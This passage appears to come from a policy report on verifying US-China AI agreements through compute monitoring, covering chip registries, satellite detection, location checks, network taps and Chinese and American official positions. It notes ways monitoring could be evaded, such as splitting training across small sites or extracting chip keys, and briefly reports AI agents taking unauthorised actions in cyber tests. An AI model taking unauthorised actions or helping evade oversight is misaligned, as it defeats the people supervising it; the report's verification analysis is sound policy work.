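The effect of China's military inferiority is much harder to separate from that of the military harm inspection could do. In the one case where China refuses outright, it is both the weaker party and the one with the most to lose from inspection. The test ban helps a little, since China signed it after carrying out 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 American ones. China's failure to ratify might reflect that inferiority or follow from the American failure to ratify. Four cases are too few to settle this. If inferiority is the main obstacle, China's refusal should soften as its arsenal approaches the American one, but if the main obstacle is military harm, a larger arsenal would give China more to hide.

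## What would compute monitoring ask of China, and what has Beijing said?

Compute monitoring would measure a country's computation by checking how many advanced AI chips it has, where they are and what they are being used for. No treaty requires this yet, so the methods come from researchers' proposals, many of which would have the United States and China check each other.

The proposals concentrate on chips because developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised processors that run for weeks or months. The total number of arithmetic operations in a training run is a rough guide to how capable and how dangerous the finished model might be. American rules have placed extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed 10^26 operations.

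Suppose a Chinese developer has 20,000 chips, each sustaining 7×10^14 operations a second. That is about 70% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a standard unit.

20,000 × 7×10^14 = 1.4×10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ 1.4×10^19 = 7.1 million seconds, or about 83 days

The same run would take 41 days with 40,000 chips and 331 days with 5,000, so a monitor has to know both how many chips the run used and for how long.

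The statistics that outsiders use to check China's emissions give neither number. Customs records can show that chips arrived, but not how much they were used. The run would also be too small to show up in energy statistics. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, including cooling, it would use some 40 million kilowatt-hours, or four millionths of the roughly 10 trillion that China uses each year.

Researchers have proposed six main kinds of check, listed here roughly by how much access they need:

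| Check | What it reveals | How ready it is | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and production records | How many chips exist, who owns them and where they went | Feasible now for chips made outside China | Self-report, though foreign makers' records need no Chinese consent |
| Satellite images and public records | Large data centres and their approximate power use | In use now | None, since this is remote measurement |
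| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where a chip is | About a year for basic versions, longer for ones that resist a state | Remote replies from the chip, by agreement or as a condition of sale |
| Power and network measurements | How busy a group of chips is, and whether it could be training with other groups | Some need only small changes to existing equipment | On-site access to install the devices |
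| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips are present, and whether any leave | Ready now | Continuing on-site access |
| Proof of what a chip computed | Whether the declared work is the work the chip did | Mostly years away | On-site access, plus records of the work itself |

### Counting chips and finding buildings

A registry would list each chip with its owner and location. It would be a self-report, like a greenhouse gas inventory, but outsiders could check much of it against the supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Monitors could follow each new chip from factory to data centre, and the governments that host these companies could start doing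 this without asking Beijing.

Outsiders could not count the chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese designers such as Huawei this way, just as trade records do not show how much coal China mines. American export controls give China a strong reason to make more of its own chips, so the part of its stock that outsiders can count without its help may gradually shrink.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. If an official Chinese count were 2% too low, it would miss 22,400 chips, more than the 20,000 in the example. Outsiders could easily overlook a 2% error in China's carbon dioxide figures, but it would matter much less there.

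Satellites can find data centres by their cooling equipment. They reliably detect those that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The example cluster would use about 20 megawatts, so a satellite should find it if all the chips were in one place. But developers can split a training run between sites, and four sites with 5,000 chips each would use 5 megawatts apiece and could escape notice. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give 5,000 chips as an example of a group that could contribute to a hidden run, and recommend tracking the chips themselves instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

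Epoch AI has so far located facilities holding 15% of the world's frontier chips, although it looked only for large, visible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of any monitoring system to fail. Satellite images of a site also cannot show whether its chips are training a model or serving one to customers.

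### Chips that report where they are

A chip can show roughly where it is by replying quickly to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has gone at most 1,000 kilometres each way, and the chip cannot be in Beijing. A delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. Using several servers in different places narrows the location down.

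Location checks are weakest at confirming which chip is replying. Each chip signs its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracts that key can make another machine answer in its place. A determined government might manage this, so Scher and Thiergart think location checks need better chip security. Some chips already in use could get a second processor to provide it.

The standard is lower for ordinary smuggling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for, and estimates that all of them could be working in about a year. The US Commerce Department, the exporters or accredited auditors would carry them out. The checks are meant to enforce American export controls, but the paper adds that they could also help monitor future international agreements.

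This double use makes location checks hard to place among the four levels of access. They resemble expert review from afar because no foreigner enters China. But the replies are automatic, and a government cannot comment on a draft before anyone else sees the result, as China could under its climate reviews. An exporter could also build the function into a chip before selling it, in which case Beijing's only consent would be a Chinese company's purchase of the chip.

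### Inside the data centre

Most checks on what chips are doing require someone to install equipment first. Meters on the power supply can show when a cluster is working hard. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these readings could reliably distinguish training from other work if a state was trying to disguise the training, though temporary access to the code would help. They are more hopeful about limiting the cables between chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions in text sends out very little. Engineers could connect chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones outside. The groups could serve users but could not efficiently train a large model together, and inspectors would not have to read any code.

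Other proposals would record the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method of monitoring everything that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both governments have to trust. This is useful because Beijing and Washington would be unlikely to trust each other's chips to report on their data centres. The technology company Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, also favours network taps and power monitors, which would test narrow claims while keeping the model and its training data private.

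Human inspectors need no new technology. They could enter a data centre, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often stand in for technical methods that do not exist yet. So the less access a government is willing to give foreign inspectors, the longer it must wait for devices that can replace them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how far this could go. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At the speed in the example, the 20,000 chips would reach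 the 10^24 limit in about 20 hours, while 16 chips would take almost three years. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, China's best-known model of 2025, which took about 4×10^24 operations, and a comparable model that OpenAI released openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they propose reaching it in stages.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an ordinary Chinese chemical plant can expect an inspection about once every 90 years. The proposed compute-monitoring treaty would put inspectors inside every substantial AI data centre, including commercial ones that hold other companies' secrets.

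### Proving what a chip computed

A verifier who knows only that 20,000 chips ran for 83 days cannot tell whether they trained one model or did something else, such as answering customers' questions. Proposals address this with compute accounting. A data centre logs its chips' work, and a verifier confirms enough of the log that too little unexplained chip time remains for a violation.

If the verifier confirms 95% of the example cluster's work over the 83 days, the remaining 5% could hide up to 5×10^24 operations. That is well under a limit of 10^26 but five times a limit of 10^24. To enforce the lower limit, the verifier would have to confirm at least 99% of the work. A stricter limit on training therefore requires more intrusive monitoring.

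A verifier could confirm the log by repeating part of the work and comparing the results. The verifier would need the developer's code and data, so both governments would have to trust the data centre used for the repeat, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". An alternative is to fix a secure processor to each chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work without revealing the contents. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version within two years and fit it to existing chips. The 2026 fingerprinting paper still treated tamper-proof casings as a proposal.

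Researchers' views on whether verification is ready depend on which agreement they have in mind. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by specialists at Oxford, Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere, finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others after major investment. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they studied need years of research. These conclusions are compatible because a promise about where chips are is much easier to check than one about what they computed. Neither group thinks a state could check much of what chips computed without some cooperation from the country concerned.

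### What Beijing has said and done

China's most direct reaction to chip tracking came on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia had designed this chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator said that American legislators wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American specialists considered the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone control them remotely.

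The regulator had reason to worry, although it published no technical evidence that the H20 contained anything of the kind. That May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. The summons also suited China's industrial policy, because it gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. The summons shows that Beijing objects to tracking that a foreign government imposes through a product. It is weaker evidence of how Beijing would view tracking under a treaty that covered American chips on the same terms, because nobody had offered one.

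A year later, on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring" as he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The phrase sounds more welcoming, but it could describe a Chinese agency monitoring Chinese models as well as an arrangement between states.

Chinese scholars have been more specific, though they do not speak for the government. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), who teaches at Tsinghua University, cites the speech and a report from Britain's AI Security Institute about 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cyber tests. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Dong is asking for proof when the latest failures were American. But a government could welcome proof that a system is safe and still refuse proof of how many chips its country owns.

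The United States and China had held no official talks on AI since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks. American officials hoped to form a joint working group of people with technical knowledge and the authority to negotiate before Xi's visit to the United States in September. After several delays, AI became one item in trade negotiations between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the two sides discussed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security.

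At the September summit, the United States and China committed to a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two governments' nearly identical versions of the agreement together. In both, the dialogue's purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next meeting would be in November.

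Of the four levels of access, an incident channel falls under self-report, because each government decides when something has gone wrong and what to tell the other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

Two days after the announcement, a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China prefers international bodies in arms control for the same reason, which is that it would not face only its strongest rival there. A UN forum would also include the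 many developing countries that China has been courting. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at the July conference.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). This promise would be among the hardest in the field to verify,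 because an outsider would have to look inside a country's command systems.

The September announcements on AI, Guo's answer and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention verification, inspections or chip counts. In November 2009, by contrast, China's climate ambassador told reporters exactly which climate actions foreigners could verify and which they could not. The silence on AI may reflect reluctance, or the talks may not have got that far. Washington has not publicly made a formal request for Beijing to answer.

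The closest official reference to checking came from the American side. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before their release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He could have meant that the two governments would compare their testing methods, or that each would see the other's results. Only the second would be verification, and it would raise a further difficulty that Scher and Thiergart describe, that of showing that the tested model is the one the developer actually uses.

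### Washington's objections and its chip rules

The United States has not offered to accept compute monitoring either. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that he thought would hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026; Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance, when asked earlier about pausing dangerous AI development, said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well. Verification is meant to address that worry, but someone would first have to want a limit.

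American policy at home is also mostly voluntary. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. The administration, which had opposed restrictions, then issued an executive order for 30 days of voluntary government oversight before a model's release. The United States would find it hard to ask China for compulsory checks that American companies can decline.

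Chip controls explain Chinese suspicion better than speeches do. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has repeatedly tightened the limits. Another rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Chinese developers had been able to rent such chips abroad without importing them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quoted analysts who saw the new curbs as a test of the improved relationship, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed chips and export controls among the disputes that the meeting left unresolved.

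To enforce rules like these, American officials need to know where chips are and who is using them, and a compute treaty would require the same information. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls would make monitoring easier, because they concentrate chips in fewer countries. But a location check could also help Washington enforce a limit that applies only to China, and Chinese officials have no assurance that data they handed over for a safety agreement would not guide the next round of controls. American negotiators could keep treaty data separate from export enforcement, for example by giving it to an international body that may not pass it on, but none has publicly proposed doing so.

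### Where researchers would start

Most authors who have considered the politics suggest starting with steps that need little access. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues for "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic. Each country would work on safety at home, so neither would have to open a data centre to the other. This could begin at once, but it would give neither government much evidence of what the other was doing.

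*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from IAPS, the American institute where Grunewald works, proposes building on the incident channel. It takes its format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces meet to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. After an incident, the two sides would consult and review what happened, which would go beyond self-reporting because each government could question the other's account.

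Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over chips and military uses leaves any such talks vulnerable to worries about intent, access and verification. A narrow agenda would reduce that risk but delay the question of access, and some of the technology takes years to develop.

Several authors therefore want specialists from both countries to work on verification before their governments have agreed on anything to verify. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered which kinds of joint research might leak sensitive information or help a rival build more dangerous systems. They found verification mechanisms to be one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on the history of nuclear arms control to propose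 an expert exchange on verification. He advises doing the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and settling definitions early. Definitions would be difficult for compute monitoring, since the parties would have to decide which processors count as AI chips and when several clusters count as one.

The clearest sign of Chinese interest in this approach is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which the Safe AI Forum, an organisation promoting international cooperation on AI safety, published five days after the Shenzhen meeting. Its twelve authors include the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong as well as American and European researchers. They set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and ask how governments could turn broad goals into claims specific enough to check. A claim such as "This site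 has 20,000 chips, and none has left since March" would be specific enough, unlike "Keep AI under human control".

Shih and colleagues recommend joint research on methods both sides could trust, and say that practical arrangements will need to be tested and to involve public authorities and companies. They do not present any mechanism as ready for the two governments to adopt. The paper shows that Chinese academics can discuss verification openly with Americans and publish the result under their own names. It does not commit Beijing, and officials could later reject ideas that academics have explored.

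Proposals for AI institutions also borrow from climate policy, though not usually for inspections. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model for a body that would build scientific agreement about AI risks, and agencies such as the IAEA as models for setting standards and monitoring. One reason for caution about copying climate reporting is that the Paris rules let China publish figures for a year that ended three years earlier. In that time, the 20,000 chips in the example could complete 13 training runs of 10^26 operations, one after another.
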